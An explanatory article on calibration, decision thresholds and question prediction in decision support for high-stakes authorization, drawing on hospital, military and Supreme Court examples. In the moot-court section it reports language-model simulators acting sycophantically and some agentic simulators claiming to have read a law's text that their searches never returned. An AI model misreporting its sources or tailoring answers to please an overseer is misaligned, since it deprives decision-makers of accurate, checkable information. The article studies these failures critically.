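# Calibrated confidence in decision support for high-stakes human authorization

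## Authorization, decision support and what a stated probability means

A decision-support system is software that gathers, ranks or interprets information for a person who makes a decision. Armed forces use these systems to find and rank targets, doctors use them to estimate a patient's risk of disease, and security teams use them to judge whether a network alarm is a real attack. Many of these decisions need authorization, the formal approval required before an action can go ahead. The authorizer is the person who gives or refuses that approval and is accountable for the choice. Along with its findings, a system may give the authorizer a confidence figure, which is its stated probability that a claim or recommendation is correct. It can also predict the authorizer's questions and attach a probability to each answer. How useful these figures are depends on how the system produced them and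 whether earlier figures of the same kind matched how often the claims were correct.

### What happens before the approval

In computing, "authorization" mostly means permission to use a file or a machine. One definition in the glossary entry *authorization* by NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is closer to the sense needed here: a senior official's decision to let an information system operate, explicitly accepting the risk to the organization, to individuals and to the country. Authorizing a strike or a shutdown is a different kind of act, but it also involves accepting risk, because the authorizer both agrees that a claim is probably true and takes on the consequences if it is false.

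A military system may give a commander a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level and an estimate of civilian harm, and the commander approves or refuses a strike. A medical system may estimate a patient's ten-year risk of heart disease at 20%, and a doctor decides whether to start preventive treatment.

*Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) reviewed mostly American military systems and sorted their tasks into situational awareness, planning and execution, and prediction. Vendors often sell all of these in one product. This is awkward for an authorizer because two different kinds of claim can appear on one screen as percentages that look alike. "This vehicle is a missile launcher" is a claim about the present that someone could check, while "destroying it will halt the advance" is a forecast about how people will behave.

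The authorizer also sees only the end of a longer process. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo on military AI by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes a hypothetical strike. Analysts ask the system for targets, and it combines intercepted messages, satellite images and social media posts into a ranked list. One analyst picks a target and asks for ways to strike it. When the target prepares to move, the analyst asks for options that use only the forces already in place, and the system now suggests a munition with a larger blast radius. The commander and a military lawyer then weigh the chance that the target escapes against the added danger to civilians. By then the ranking has pushed other sites out of view and the software has worked out the strike options, so the commander can refuse those options but can hardly approve one that was never shown.

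Human briefing officers also decide what to leave out. Rosen and Anderson-Samways worry about the software because its pace and scale make its recommendations hard to check independently when time is short. They argue from an illustrative scenario and from failures seen in experiments, which are good evidence that the authorizer's dependence on the software exists but weaker evidence of how often it leads to a wrong approval. The confidence figure is especially important because it may be the only part of the system's output that shows the authorizer any doubt.

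### Probability, calibration and discrimination

Probability here means how likely a claim is to be true given the available information, on a scale from 0 to 1. When a hospital's network alarm goes off, the claim that an intruder is inside the network is already true or false. A probability of 0.87 describes how strongly the evidence supports that claim, and more evidence could raise or lower the figure. For some questions, more data cannot remove all the uncertainty. Probasco and colleagues give the example of a coin that many flips have shown to be fair, whose next flip is still 50-50. They argue that an enemy's next move is partly uncertain in the same way.

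Calibration means that stated probabilities match frequencies, so that claims stated at 80% are true 80% of the time. The idea comes from weather forecasting. *Classifier Calibration*, a survey by Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), quotes an explanation that Britain's Met Office used to give the public. A dry day does not make a forecast of an 80% chance of rain wrong, because the forecast did not present rain as certain. But over many days with that forecast, we would expect rain on about 80% of them.

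A single claim is neither calibrated nor miscalibrated. Suppose the hospital disconnects its network after a report at 0.87 and the technicians find no intruder. The figure may still have been sound, since a calibrated system is wrong in about 13 of every 100 such reports. Finding an intruder would not show that the figure was sound either, because calibration can only be judged over a fairly large collection of claims. Silva Filho and colleagues reproduce a table of 123 rain forecasts from 1920. On 15 occasions the forecast probability was between 40% and 49%, and rain fell on eight of them, or 53%. The forecasts look slightly too low, but with only 15 cases, one more or one fewer wet day would change the share by almost seven percentage points.

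Calibration is harder to check in a hospital than in a weather office, because serious alarms are less frequent than daily forecasts. Over 20 reports with a stated probability of 0.87, a calibrated system would be right about 17 times, and a system whose claims were true only 75% of the time would be right about 15 times. Chance can easily produce that difference. Evidence of calibration therefore tends to come from other hospitals or earlier tests, and it helps the director only to the extent that the present case resembles the cases in that evidence.

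Discrimination is how well confidence figures separate true claims from false ones. A system can have discrimination without calibration, or calibration without discrimination. If 30 of every 100 alarms are real, a system that assigns 0.30 to every alarm is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling real alarms from false ones. A system that assigns 0.90 to every real intrusion and 0.89 to every false alarm separates the two perfectly, but a director who took 0.89 at face value would think an intrusion was very likely when every alarm with that figure was false.

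Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) give a real example from medicine in *Calibration*. They compare two models that estimate the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, which other researchers had tested on two million British patients. On the usual measure of discrimination, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, NICE Framingham scored slightly higher than QRISK2 (0.776 against 0.771), but it overestimated risk. At the traditional 20% cut-off for intervention, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and NICE Framingham would select 206, nearly twice as many.

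That error is overconfidence, which means stating probabilities higher than the share of claims that prove correct. Users often cannot tell whether a model is overconfident because nobody has checked. *Machine Learning for Warfarin Therapy*, a review of models that help to dose a blood thinner, found no study that had assessed calibration. The review notes that without this check, a stated 80% chance of reaching the right level of the drug's effect might be 40% or 95%. *Deep learning in the early diagnosis of acute aortic dissection*, a review on tears in the body's main artery, found one study that reported calibration.

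### The hospital case

Even a perfectly calibrated probability is not enough to decide what to do. *A Critical Methodological Review of Clinical Scores*, on diagnosing appendicitis in children, warns against confusing calibration with the choice of a threshold, the point at which a prediction leads to an action such as an operation. The threshold depends on how bad each possible mistake would be.

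In a hypothetical case, a hospital's security system reports an intrusion with a confidence figure of 0.87, and the director must decide at once whether to disconnect the hospital's network. The director's role, at least, is realistic. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) notes that an organization's leaders may have authority over drastic responses such as shutting down critical services. It also says that incident policies usually specify which roles may disconnect equipment.

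The director can make two mistakes. Disconnecting when there is no intruder does 20 units of harm, because ambulances go elsewhere, clinics close, and doctors lose access to records and test results. Staying connected when there is an intruder does 5 units. The units are arbitrary, and only their ratio matters. Each number is the extra harm compared with making the right choice. Disconnecting during a real attack also closes clinics, so the 5 units are the harm of staying connected beyond what disconnecting would have caused.

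Write p for the probability that the intrusion is real. If the director disconnects, the mistake happens with probability 1 − p, and the expected loss is (1 − p) × 20. If the director refuses, the expected loss is p × 5. Disconnecting is the better choice when its expected loss is the smaller of the two, and the losses are equal when 20 − 20p = 5p, which gives p = 20/25. In general terms, the decision threshold, the probability above which authorizing has a lower expected loss than refusing, is

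p* = C(needless) / (C(needless) + C(missed)) = 20 / (20 + 5) = 0.80

where C(needless) is the cost of a needless disconnection and C(missed) the cost of a missed intrusion.

Medicine has long used this formula. Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) applied the same reasoning to a physician who can withhold treatment, treat, or run a test first. The director has no time for a test, so the simpler version without one applies. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write that version as 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who does not. With B at 5 and H at 20, the result is 0.80, as before.

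Other estimates of benefit and harm give very different thresholds. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (Rothblum and Yona, 2022) cites values for colorectal cancer in which intervening gains 89 units for a patient who has the disease and loses 1 unit for a patient who does not. The threshold is 1/90, or about 1.1%. A probability of 0.05 would be ample reason to intervene in this case, but too low for the hospital director to act on.

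The stated probability of 0.87 is above the threshold, so the director authorizes the disconnection. But suppose the system is overconfident, and only 75% of the claims to which it assigns 0.87 are true.

| Share of claims stated at 0.87 that are true | Expected loss if the director disconnects | Expected loss if the director refuses | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87% | 0.13 × 20 = 2.6 | 0.87 × 5 = 4.35 | Disconnect |
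| 75% | 0.25 × 20 = 5.0 | 0.75 × 5 = 3.75 | Refuse |

The director should have refused to disconnect, but nothing on the screen would have shown this. Over 100 such reports, disconnecting every time would cause 25 needless shutdowns and 500 units of harm, while refusing every time would result in 75 missed intrusions and 375 units of harm.

The same 12-point error can be harmless elsewhere on the scale. Disconnecting would still be right if the system had stated 0.99 and the true share were 87%, and refusing would still be right if it had stated 0.60 and the true share were 48%. Miscalibration changes a decision only when the stated probability and the true frequency fall on opposite sides of the threshold. In the director's case, the margin is seven points.

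A director who knew about the 75% would use it in place of 0.87. More often, an authorizer suspects that the figures are off but does not know in which direction. Rothblum and Yona assume that some miscalibration is unavoidable and ask which threshold is safest if all one knows is a limit on its size. In their example, a treatment helps the sick 19 times as much as it harms the healthy, so the threshold for treating is a risk of 0.05. If a patient's predicted risk is 0.04 and that figure is calibrated, the doctor should not treat. If the figure may be somewhat wrong, treating is safer, because underestimating the risk would do far more harm than overestimating it.

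They turn this into a rule for choosing the threshold that minimizes the worst possible shortfall relative to the best threshold in hindsight. In data on brain injuries, they found realistic situations in which the rule led to better decisions. The rule departs from the ordinary threshold only when one kind of error is sufficiently worse than the other, so it does not generally make up for a probability that nobody has checked.

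### Who sets the costs

The system's confidence figure concerns only whether there is an intruder, so someone has to supply the 20 and the 5. If nobody does so openly, the threshold for recommending disconnection still implies a ratio between them. A supplier that programs its product to recommend disconnection above 0.80 has decided, for every hospital that buys it, that a needless shutdown is four times as bad as a missed intrusion.

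NIST guidance has organizations make this choice in advance, by setting out their appetite for risk and keeping it up to date. It also recommends that decisions during an incident take account of safety, privacy and operations as well as computer security. A security team deciding alone might well consider the harm from a missed intrusion but overlook the effect on ambulances. For military systems, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that commanders decide when and where their forces may use such software, and prepare those forces to change its settings as the tolerance for risk changes.

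In medicine, the threshold for treatment can depend on the patient's values. Djulbegovic and colleagues multiply the threshold by a weight for how much a patient minds the harm of the treatment relative to the harm of the disease. If the threshold is 0.20 for a patient who minds both equally, it is 0.40 for one who minds the treatment's harm twice as much as the disease's. If both have a 30% probability of disease, the first should choose treatment and the second should decline it, even though both understand the probability correctly.

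They also warn against counting a harm twice. The formula requires that the costs not vary with the probability. In the hospital, the director needs to know whether 0.87 is the probability of any intrusion or of one that will do serious damage. If it is the latter, the probability already allows for intrusions that do no damage, and lowering the cost estimate to allow for them would discount the danger twice.

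Evidence can help estimate the harm a wrong decision would cause, although it rarely gives an exact figure. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world without any attacker, so it is a fair stand-in for a needless disconnection. Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, detected disruptions at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals they could observe. Of 1,098 affected services, 239 dealt directly with patient care, including systems for viewing scans and monitoring unborn babies. The researchers probed the hospitals' systems from the internet, so they could count services that went down but not patients who were harmed.

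An attack in New Mexico shows how quickly a director may have to decide whether to shut systems down. On October 26, 2026, the University of New Mexico's health system detected a breach at about 11:30 in the morning. About 40 minutes later it told staff to shut down and unplug their computers, according to Help Net Security's *Cyberattack disrupts University of New Mexico hospitals, extortion group claims attack* (2026). It diverted ambulances and cancelled appointments at more than 30 clinics. The system runs the state's only highest-level trauma centre, according to ABC News's *Cybersecurity issue forces New Mexico hospital to divert patients and close clinics* (2026). These reports do not separate the harm done by the attackers from the harm caused by the shutdown, and a director would need both estimates to weigh one against the other.

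Ireland's health service made the opposite mistake in 2021. On March 31, its antivirus software detected two tools that ransomware gangs often use, but the software was only in monitoring mode and the service identified no incident, according to The Irish Times' *Timeline to a cyberattack*. In May the criminals installed more malware and moved into the systems of several hospitals. A director recalling this might rate the harm of a missed intrusion at 20, the same as a needless shutdown, and the threshold would drop to 0.50. A director who rated it at 3 would have a threshold of 20/23, or about 0.87, and the two choices would be almost equally good given the system's report.

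### The dispute over a common scale

All of this assumes that one can express a delayed operation and a stolen file, or a dead civilian and a captured bridge, in the same units. Many people think this is impossible for some harms. The problem is a practical one in the law of war, whose principle of proportionality calls for an acceptable relation between the legitimate destruction an attack causes and its unwanted side effects. A committee that reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the international war crimes tribunal (ICTY) found the principle easier to state than to apply. Its *Final Report to the Prosecutor*, as quoted by the Institute for War and Peace Reporting (IWPR), explains that the comparison is often "between unlike quantities and values", such as innocent lives and a particular military objective.

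Philosophers call this problem incommensurability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes how two options can seem neither better than one another nor equally good. If disconnecting and staying connected were such a pair, a ratio of 20 to 5 would be made up, because no ratio would be correct.

There are two replies, of unequal strength. The first is that things can be compared even if they lack a common unit. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, observes that philosophers have used "incommensurability" for various loosely related ideas, with the lack of a common measure at their core. In an earlier thesis, *Incomparability and Practical Reason* (1997), Chang argued that nothing of value is strictly incomparable with anything else, and that there are more ways to compare than people usually suppose. This position is contested, and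 it would give the director only a judgment that one mistake is worse than the other, while the formula requires how many times worse it is.

Anyone who approves some actions and refuses others already has a threshold. Djulbegovic (2014) argues that doctors who are unsure whether a patient has a disease often weigh the harms and benefits by intuition, but there must still be some probability at which they would switch from not treating to treating. That probability implies how bad they consider one error relative to the other. A director who would disconnect at 0.87 and refuse at 0.70 is acting as if a needless shutdown were between 2.3 and 6.7 times as bad as a missed intrusion, even if nobody in the hospital ever wrote down a number. Refusing to put the harms on one scale doesn't avoid the trade-off, and it makes the weighting harder to challenge because nobody can see it.

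This seems right, but it gives only the ratio that a person's choices imply, not a reason to think the ratio is a good one. People may also have no steady threshold. Someone might disconnect at 0.75 on Monday and refuse at 0.85 on Friday, in which case there is no ratio to recover.

Legality fits the scheme worst of all, because a deliberate attack on civilians is unlawful however large the expected benefit. A legal prohibition is therefore better understood as a limit on which options the authorizer may consider than as one more harm to weigh against the benefits. Uncertainty still matters, because the claim that a building is a military objective may be false, and somebody has to decide how probable it must be before attacking the building is an option.

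## Predicting questions from a decision-maker's record

Before disconnecting the hospital's network based on an 87% figure, the director will probably want to ask which machines show signs of an intruder, how long the emergency department would be without records, or whether the backups are safe. A decision-support system that can predict those questions can have answers ready. One way to predict them is to model the decision-maker from their past questions, writing and decisions. Another is to work out which facts would change the decision, regardless of who is asking.

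### From a record to a prepared answer

To model the director, someone first has to collect the record, which might include minutes of past emergency meetings, emails about earlier alarms, and a list of the shutdowns the director approved or refused. The system then needs the present case, meaning the alarm, the machines involved, and anything people have already said in the meeting. From the record and the case, it predicts the question this director is most likely to ask next, then searches the case material and drafts an answer.

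The system might estimate a 0.9 probability that the director will ask about backups and a 0.6 probability that its answer ("the backups are clean") is correct. These probabilities are easy to confuse, and the system could be very good at estimating the first kind and poor at estimating the second. If the screen shows one percentage beside a question and its answer, the director needs to know which probability it is.

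The systems in this section use language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce new text. Greil (2026), a law professor who has built software for preparing court arguments, describes three ways to give such a model a person's record. In retrieval, the software stores the record in a searchable index and gives the model the passages most similar to the current case. Fine-tuning trains the model further on examples from the record, which changes the model itself. In pre-computation, a person or program extracts features of each question in the record beforehand, such as its type, and the model uses those features.

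Simple retrieval finds similar examples but doesn't show how typical they are. If the director asked about insurance after one alarm and about patients after the other 19, a search could return the insurance question just because that alarm resembled today's. Learning what the director usually asks requires counting questions across the whole record. Fine-tuning can teach a model such habits, but its predictions are then hard to trace back to the evidence for them.

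The questions also depend on the case, sometimes more than on the person asking them. By Greil's count, 21% of the questions in one US Supreme Court argument about tariffs concerned the text of a statute, compared with 8% across the Court's whole term. A model based only on the justices' general habits would have predicted too few questions about the text.

### Simulating Supreme Court justices

The Supreme Court is a good place to test this method because its nine justices question lawyers aloud and the Court publishes transcripts. Lawyers prepare with moot courts, rehearsals in which colleagues or former judges play the justices. *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could play the justices instead.

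For each test item, the simulator received the facts of a case, the legal question, the transcript up to a certain point, and the name of the justice who spoke next. It had to produce that justice's remark. The transcripts came from 62 cases and contained 168 stretches of questioning, each beginning with a lawyer's opening statement and averaging 89 turns.

The researchers built two kinds of simulator. The prompt-based kind gave a model a single written instruction, which had three versions. The simplest was to act as a named justice. The second added a short profile of the justice's legal philosophy and politics, and the third placed the justice on the panel of a student competition with orders to call out even small logical errors. The researchers ran this kind on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-120b. The agentic kind, which used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and gpt-oss-120b,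 let the model take up to ten steps before answering, in which it could reason, search the case filings and legal commentary, or look up the justice's voting history.

The researchers gave the models a fairly limited record of each justice, either a paragraph of description or a summary of votes, and not an archive of past questions, although the models' training data probably included a good deal about all nine justices. Adding the written profile did not noticeably change the tone of the questions. The results therefore indicate how well general-purpose models can imitate famous judges, but not how much a detailed record would add.

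A justice could reasonably ask many different things at any point, so Zhang and colleagues used 20 measures instead of looking for one correct question. The measures fall into two layers. The first, realism, covers whether a simulated justice behaves plausibly, and the second covers whether the questions would be useful practice.

| Layer | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | Objects when a lawyer breaches courtroom decorum | Less than 40% of the time, even for the best simulators |
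| Realism | Objects when a lawyer switches sides or makes a political provocation | Less than 10% of the time |
| Realism | Human evaluators prefer the remark to an alternative | 56% for the best simulator, 41% for the real justices |
| Usefulness | Touches on the legal issues raised in the real argument | Over 60% of issues for five of eight simulators |
| Usefulness | Covers every part of those issues | At most 41% of issues |
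| Usefulness | Asks varied types of question | Less varied than the real justices |
| Usefulness | Catches ten kinds of faulty reasoning | Over 80% for seven of the ten kinds, for the best models |
| Usefulness | Is challenging in tone | More so than the real justices |

The researchers warn against reading the simulators' high preference scores as a success. Real justices often make procedural or neutral remarks, while the simulators were told to probe the lawyer's argument every time. A simulated remark can therefore be more interesting than the real one but predict it poorly.

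The two figures for legal issues are closer to what a briefing team would want to know. For 30 stretches of questioning, a language model listed every legal issue that came up. Each simulator then made 27 attempts at generating questions in response to the opening statement, three for each of the nine justices. A second model judged whether those questions covered each issue on the list. The share of issues covered varied by case, from about half to about 90%.

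One tax case shows how much the broad and detailed standards differ. The issue was whether rulings by the tax authority's appeals office formally bind the authority or are informal and have no future effect. A simulated justice asked why a taxpayer could not appeal one part of such a ruling. This question counted as covering the issue broadly, but not in detail. A lawyer who had practised answering it would have expected the topic, but might still have had no answer on whether the rulings were binding.

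The 60% figure has three limitations. It pools the questions of all nine simulated justices, so it mostly measures whether a topic will come up, not who will raise it. It also takes no account of simulated questions that matched nothing in the real argument. Finally, gpt-oss-120b both judged coverage and powered the simulator that ranked first on the broad measure, so the judging may have been biased in that simulator's favour.

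The simulators were also weak on hypotheticals, the invented cases that judges use to test how far a rule reaches. In a later summary in *Facts & Fictions*, Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues report that the simulators almost never asked them, though the original paper describes "some coverage" under one of its classification schemes. A hospital director might ask, "If this alarm had come from the visitors' wifi, would you still want me to disconnect?" The answer would show whether the recommendation depends on where the intruder is, which can't be determined from the 0.87 alone.

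The simulators scored lowest on tests of whether they would object to bad behaviour. GPT-4o wrote 50 remarks that breached decorum, 50 that provoked a justice politically and 50 in which the lawyer argued for the other side. In one example, a lawyer mocked the bench about fedoras and cigars, and the simulated justice went on asking about the text of a rule. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to sycophancy, a tendency to go along with the user that models pick up when developers train them on human preferences. No real justice heard these remarks, so the tests compare the simulators with what the researchers expected a justice to do. The scoring for political provocation was also narrow. It checked whether the justice had called out inconsistent argument, so a sharp reply on other grounds might not have counted. This does less to explain why the simulators missed lawyers who had changed sides.

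All five models date from 2024 or 2025. Much stronger ones have come out since, so these percentages may not be the limit of what the method can do.

### The tariffs argument

The best-known use of question prediction is Neal Katyal's preparation for *Learning Resources v. Trump*. Katyal, a lawyer who had argued more than 50 cases before the Supreme Court, challenged President Trump's tariffs there in November 2025, and the Court ruled against them 6-3. In a TED talk released in May 2026, he credited part of his preparation to a system he had developed with Harvey, a legal AI company. He said he had trained it on every question the justices had asked in 25 years and on everything they had written. Bloomberg Law's *Katyal's Boast of AI Role in Tariff Win Draws Swift Blowback* (2026) reports that he showed predicted questions beside the court transcript and called some "almost verbatim". One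 was Justice Barrett's question about licence fees, which he said the system had predicted a month ahead.

Katyal told Lat (2026), in *Supremely Cringe*, that he had no financial relationship with Harvey and paid the same price as other customers. As Greil points out, he did not say how many questions the system predicted or how many of those the justices asked. A few close matches could come from a short list that was mostly right or a very long one that was mostly wrong. Katyal did mention that Barrett asked one question the system had not predicted, but a single miss is not enough to calculate a hit rate. Harvey's published description of the product gives no hit rate either.

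Greil also doubts that the licence-fee prediction needed a model of Justice Barrett. A month before the argument, the lower court's opinion and the government's opening brief had already discussed the precedent that raised the licence issue. Several justices pursued the issue, and forms of the word "license" came up more than a hundred times in the argument. Any careful reader of the file could have predicted the question. Greil sells a rival product, so he is not a neutral judge, but he concedes that the prediction would be very impressive if the system had made it without either document. Katyal has not said whether the system had them.

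Zhang and colleagues think the broad coverage figure from their moot-court study makes Katyal's slides more believable. They also think the 41% fits the complaint of another critic, law professor Josh Blackman, that many of the matches were only on the same topic.

A lawyer can predict a question and still not be ready for it. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Let's Talk about Neal Katyal's TED Talk* (2026), Blackman recalls that when Barrett asked about licences, Katyal had to ask her to repeat the question and then backed away from an apparent concession. Blackman had wanted a different lawyer to argue the case, so he is not a neutral source.

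### How to score predicted questions

Suppose a system produces 200 questions before a meeting, and each has a 5% chance of resembling something the authorizer asks, simply because they all concern the same case. We would expect ten matches by chance, and showing only the best three would make the system look predictive. A fair test therefore has to use the complete list.

The list also has to be final before the meeting starts. National Law Review's *Can Legal AI Platforms Predict U.S. Supreme Court Decisions?* (2026) followed this rule in a small test of vote predictions. It asked three legal AI products, once each, how the Court would rule in a pending case about police use of phone-location data. All three predicted that the Court would reverse the lower court, two by 5-4 and one by 7-2. The article published these answers before the ruling because, afterward, nobody could be sure that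 a "prediction" had not drawn on the ruling itself. The same precaution works for predicting questions.

After the meeting, the scorer needs two numbers:

recall = predicted questions that the authorizer asked / all questions the authorizer asked

precision = predicted questions that the authorizer asked / all questions the system predicted

Low recall means many misses, and low precision means many false alarms. Suppose the hospital director asked eight questions. One system predicted 40 questions and six came up, so its recall is 75% and its precision 15%. Another predicted ten and five came up, for a recall of 62.5% and a precision of 50%. A lawyer with a month to prepare might prefer the first system, since 34 unnecessary questions would only mean some extra work. The director has only minutes and would probably be better off with the second. The coverage figures in the moot-court study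 are a form of recall, so they aren't enough to choose between systems like these.

The scorer must also decide beforehand what counts as a match. The gap between 60% and 41% shows how much the score depends on this definition. It would help if the people judging the matches did not know which system produced each list.

Even good scores need a baseline. One useful baseline is a list of questions that the same model produces from the case without the director's record. If that list scores just as well, the record has added nothing. Another is a list by an experienced colleague, which bears on Greil's question of whether the system predicted anything that no human had. For the Supreme Court, a simple check is to compare the questions predicted for Justice Barrett with those that Justice Kagan asked. If they match Kagan's questions as well as Barrett's, the predictions reflect the case rather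 than the justice.

If the system attaches a probability to each prediction, the scorer can also check those figures for calibration once there have been enough meetings.

These scores give every question the same weight, although some questions matter more than others. A system that predicts seven of the director's eight questions has a recall of 87.5%, even if the one it misses was the only one that could have stopped a needless shutdown.

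### Ready answers and new questions

The main argument for predicting questions is that it saves time. In the New Mexico attack, about 40 minutes passed between detection and shutdown. If a director asks six questions in such a period and technicians need five minutes to look up each answer, the lookups take half an hour. With the answers ready, the director could spend that time on harder questions or act sooner. Preparing answers can also expose gaps, such as backups that nobody has tested since spring. Good aides already work this way, and software could offer the same help to people without them. Zhang and colleagues had in mind underfunded lawyers who cannot hire former judges for a rehearsal. But they did not measure whether practising with a simulator made anyone better prepared, so the benefit is plausible but unproven.

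The main risk is that a record contains only the questions a person has thought to ask. Suppose that in a dozen earlier alarms the director always asked how many patients a shutdown would affect, how long it would last and whether the backups were safe. The system prepares good answers to all three. But tonight a contractor is testing the network's defences, and the test looks just like an intrusion. The director has never asked about contractors, so the system does not predict the question and nobody looks up the answer. After three quick, well-supported replies, the director may well feel that the subject has been covered. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's wrong advice, would make that more likely.

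Something similar happened in the tariffs argument when Justice Gorsuch asked Katyal about the Indian Commerce Clause, which covers trade with Native American tribes. Katyal replied that he did not know that he had a position on it. It is not publicly known whether Harvey's system had predicted the question. Blackman notes that the government's lawyer addressed the point directly in rebuttal, so the justices did hear a prepared answer. A hospital director has no opposing lawyer to fill such a gap unless the hospital assigns someone to that role.

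A courtroom advocate also has a different aim from a briefing team. Katyal credited the system with finding an "escape route" that would let the Chief Justice vote for his side, and Harvey says it suggested how he might respond "in a manner that resonates". This is fair in court, where everyone knows the lawyer wants to win. In a briefing, the authorizer's questions are a check on the recommendation, and answers meant to satisfy the authorizer weaken that check. If the record shows that this director usually approves a shutdown after hearing that the backups are safe, a security team in a hurry could open with the backups and say little about the evidence for the intrusion.

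Rehearsing against a simulated director might not reveal that a briefing team has contradicted itself, since the simulators rarely noticed when a lawyer argued for the other side. The prepared answers also need checking, because Zhang and colleagues found that some agentic simulators claimed to have looked at the text of a law when their search results did not contain the relevant passage. A system that did this in a briefing could give the director a confident answer citing a source that nobody had read.

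A hospital could widen the list by simulating other people, such as its lawyer, the head of nursing and an engineer who has seen many false alarms. Each would bring different questioning habits, and the moot-court simulators achieved their broad coverage by simulating nine justices over repeated runs. But if nobody in the group has ever asked about contractors, combining their records will not make that question much more likely to appear.

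## Predicting questions from what would change the decision

A system can also predict useful questions without knowing anything about the hospital director. The estimated probability of an intrusion is 0.87, above the 0.80 threshold derived earlier, so the director would disconnect the network. A fact matters to this decision if learning it could lower the probability below 0.80 or change the estimated harms enough to raise the threshold above 0.87. The system can search the case for such facts, turn them into questions and rank them by how much harm the answers are likely to prevent. These are the questions a careful authorizer should ask, and they may be quite different from the ones this director usually asks.

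### What an answer is worth

The value of information is how much answering a question before the decision would reduce the expected loss. It equals the expected loss of the best choice now minus the average expected loss of the best choice after each possible answer, weighted by how likely each answer is.

Suppose the question is whether scheduled maintenance explains the alert, and a technician compares the alert with the maintenance log. If there is an intrusion, the check points to one 90% of the time. If there is none, the check still points to one 20% of the time, perhaps because someone forgot to log the work. Out of 1,000 calibrated reports at 0.87 confidence, 870 are real intrusions and 130 are false alarms, and the check divides them as follows.

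| Result of the check | Real intrusions | False alarms | Probability of intrusion | Better choice | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports an intrusion | 783 | 26 | 783/809, about 0.97 | Disconnect | 26 × 20 = 520 |
| Points to maintenance | 87 | 104 | 87/191, about 0.46 | Stay connected | 87 × 5 = 435 |

The total loss is 955 units, or about 0.96 per report. Disconnecting every time without asking would lose 2.6 per report, so the question is worth about 1.64. Asking it prevents 104 needless shutdowns but causes 87 missed intrusions, which is worthwhile only because a needless shutdown is four times as bad as a missed intrusion. No question about whether there is an intruder can be worth more than 2.6, since even a perfect answer could only reduce the loss to zero.

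The check also protects the director against overconfidence. If only 75% of the claims stated at 0.87 are true, a director who disconnects without asking loses 5.0 units per report, as we saw earlier. A director who checks first and follows the result loses only about 1.4, even if they don't know the system is overconfident.

But asking takes time. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) subtracts the burden of both asking and answering from a question's value. In the hospital, waiting does extra harm only if the intrusion is real and the director goes on to disconnect, which happens in 783 of the 1,000 cases. The maintenance check is therefore worth making if the delay does less than about 2.1 units of harm in each of those cases (1,645/783).

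Questions about harm can also be valuable. In the example, an attack left to run does 25 units of harm and a shutdown does 20. Suppose instead that the shutdown would do either 15 or 25 units, with equal probability, depending on whether the emergency department can work from printed records. If the answer is 15, the director disconnects as before. If it is 25, staying connected is better, because its expected harm is 0.87 × 25 = 21.75, which is 3.25 less than the shutdown's. There is a one-in-two chance of that answer, so the question is worth about 1.6 units, almost as much as the maintenance check.

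Now suppose the director asks which country the suspicious traffic comes from. Attackers can route traffic through almost anywhere, so the answer might move the probability only to 0.85 or 0.90. Both figures are above 0.80, so the director disconnects either way. For the average to stay at 0.87, the higher figure must come up 40% of the time, and the expected loss is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.6, the same as before. The police may want the answer later, but it has no value for this decision. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) states the general rule that a question has no positive information value if its answer does not change beliefs, permissions, or the worth of the available actions.

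Doctors face the same issue when they order tests. *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* (Decroo, Henríquez-Trujillo and colleagues, 2017) considers HIV-positive patients in Uganda who had symptoms of tuberculosis but a negative result on a basic test. It puts their probability of tuberculosis at about 17% and uses a treatment threshold of 12%, a figure borrowed from Rwanda. A negative result on the more advanced Xpert test is fairly weak evidence against the disease, and can bring a patient below 12% only if the probability started under about 28%. The test could therefore change the decision for a patient at 17%, but a patient at 40% would still be at roughly 20% after a negative result, so the doctor should treat without waiting. Testing that patient may still make sense for a different decision, because Xpert also detects resistance to one of the main drugs.

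### Tests with language models

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, had language models do this calculation. The model assigned probabilities to the possible situations, simulated the answers to each candidate question and re-estimated the probabilities after each one. It then asked the question with the highest value after subtracting a fixed penalty for asking, or acted if no question's value exceeded the penalty. In guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight selection and online shopping, the method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers had tuned the alternatives for each task.

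The method did worse when the penalty for asking questions was larger. At the highest penalty in one test it scored −0.96, while a model that never asked questions would have scored 0. This is a concern when each question a director asks delays a shutdown. The models' probabilities were also less well calibrated for medical diagnosis than for guessing animals. The researchers had to supply the value of each outcome and restrict questions to a fixed set of answers.

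#### Finding the facts that matter

Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, tested whether models could find the facts that matter when nobody had listed them. Their benchmark, Ask2Decide, has 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers or assigning nurses. The model receives a request and incomplete records, while an "operator", played by a person or another model, has the missing facts. In one task, the model plans rides for two vehicles. The records say vehicle 1 must be back by 11:40, but the operator has the correct time, 10:00, which changes the best plan. The operator also has a return time for vehicle 2, 10:40, which sounds equally important but doesn't change the best plan. Tang and colleagues call this kind of look-alike a twin.

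Optimization software works out how much each fact matters. It considers the problem with and without the fact and looks for the plan with the best worst-case result across the two. The remaining loss is the fact's regret. If one plan is best in both cases, the regret is zero and there is no need to ask about the fact. Unlike the value of information, this measure needs no probabilities, but it doesn't account for how likely the fact is to be true.

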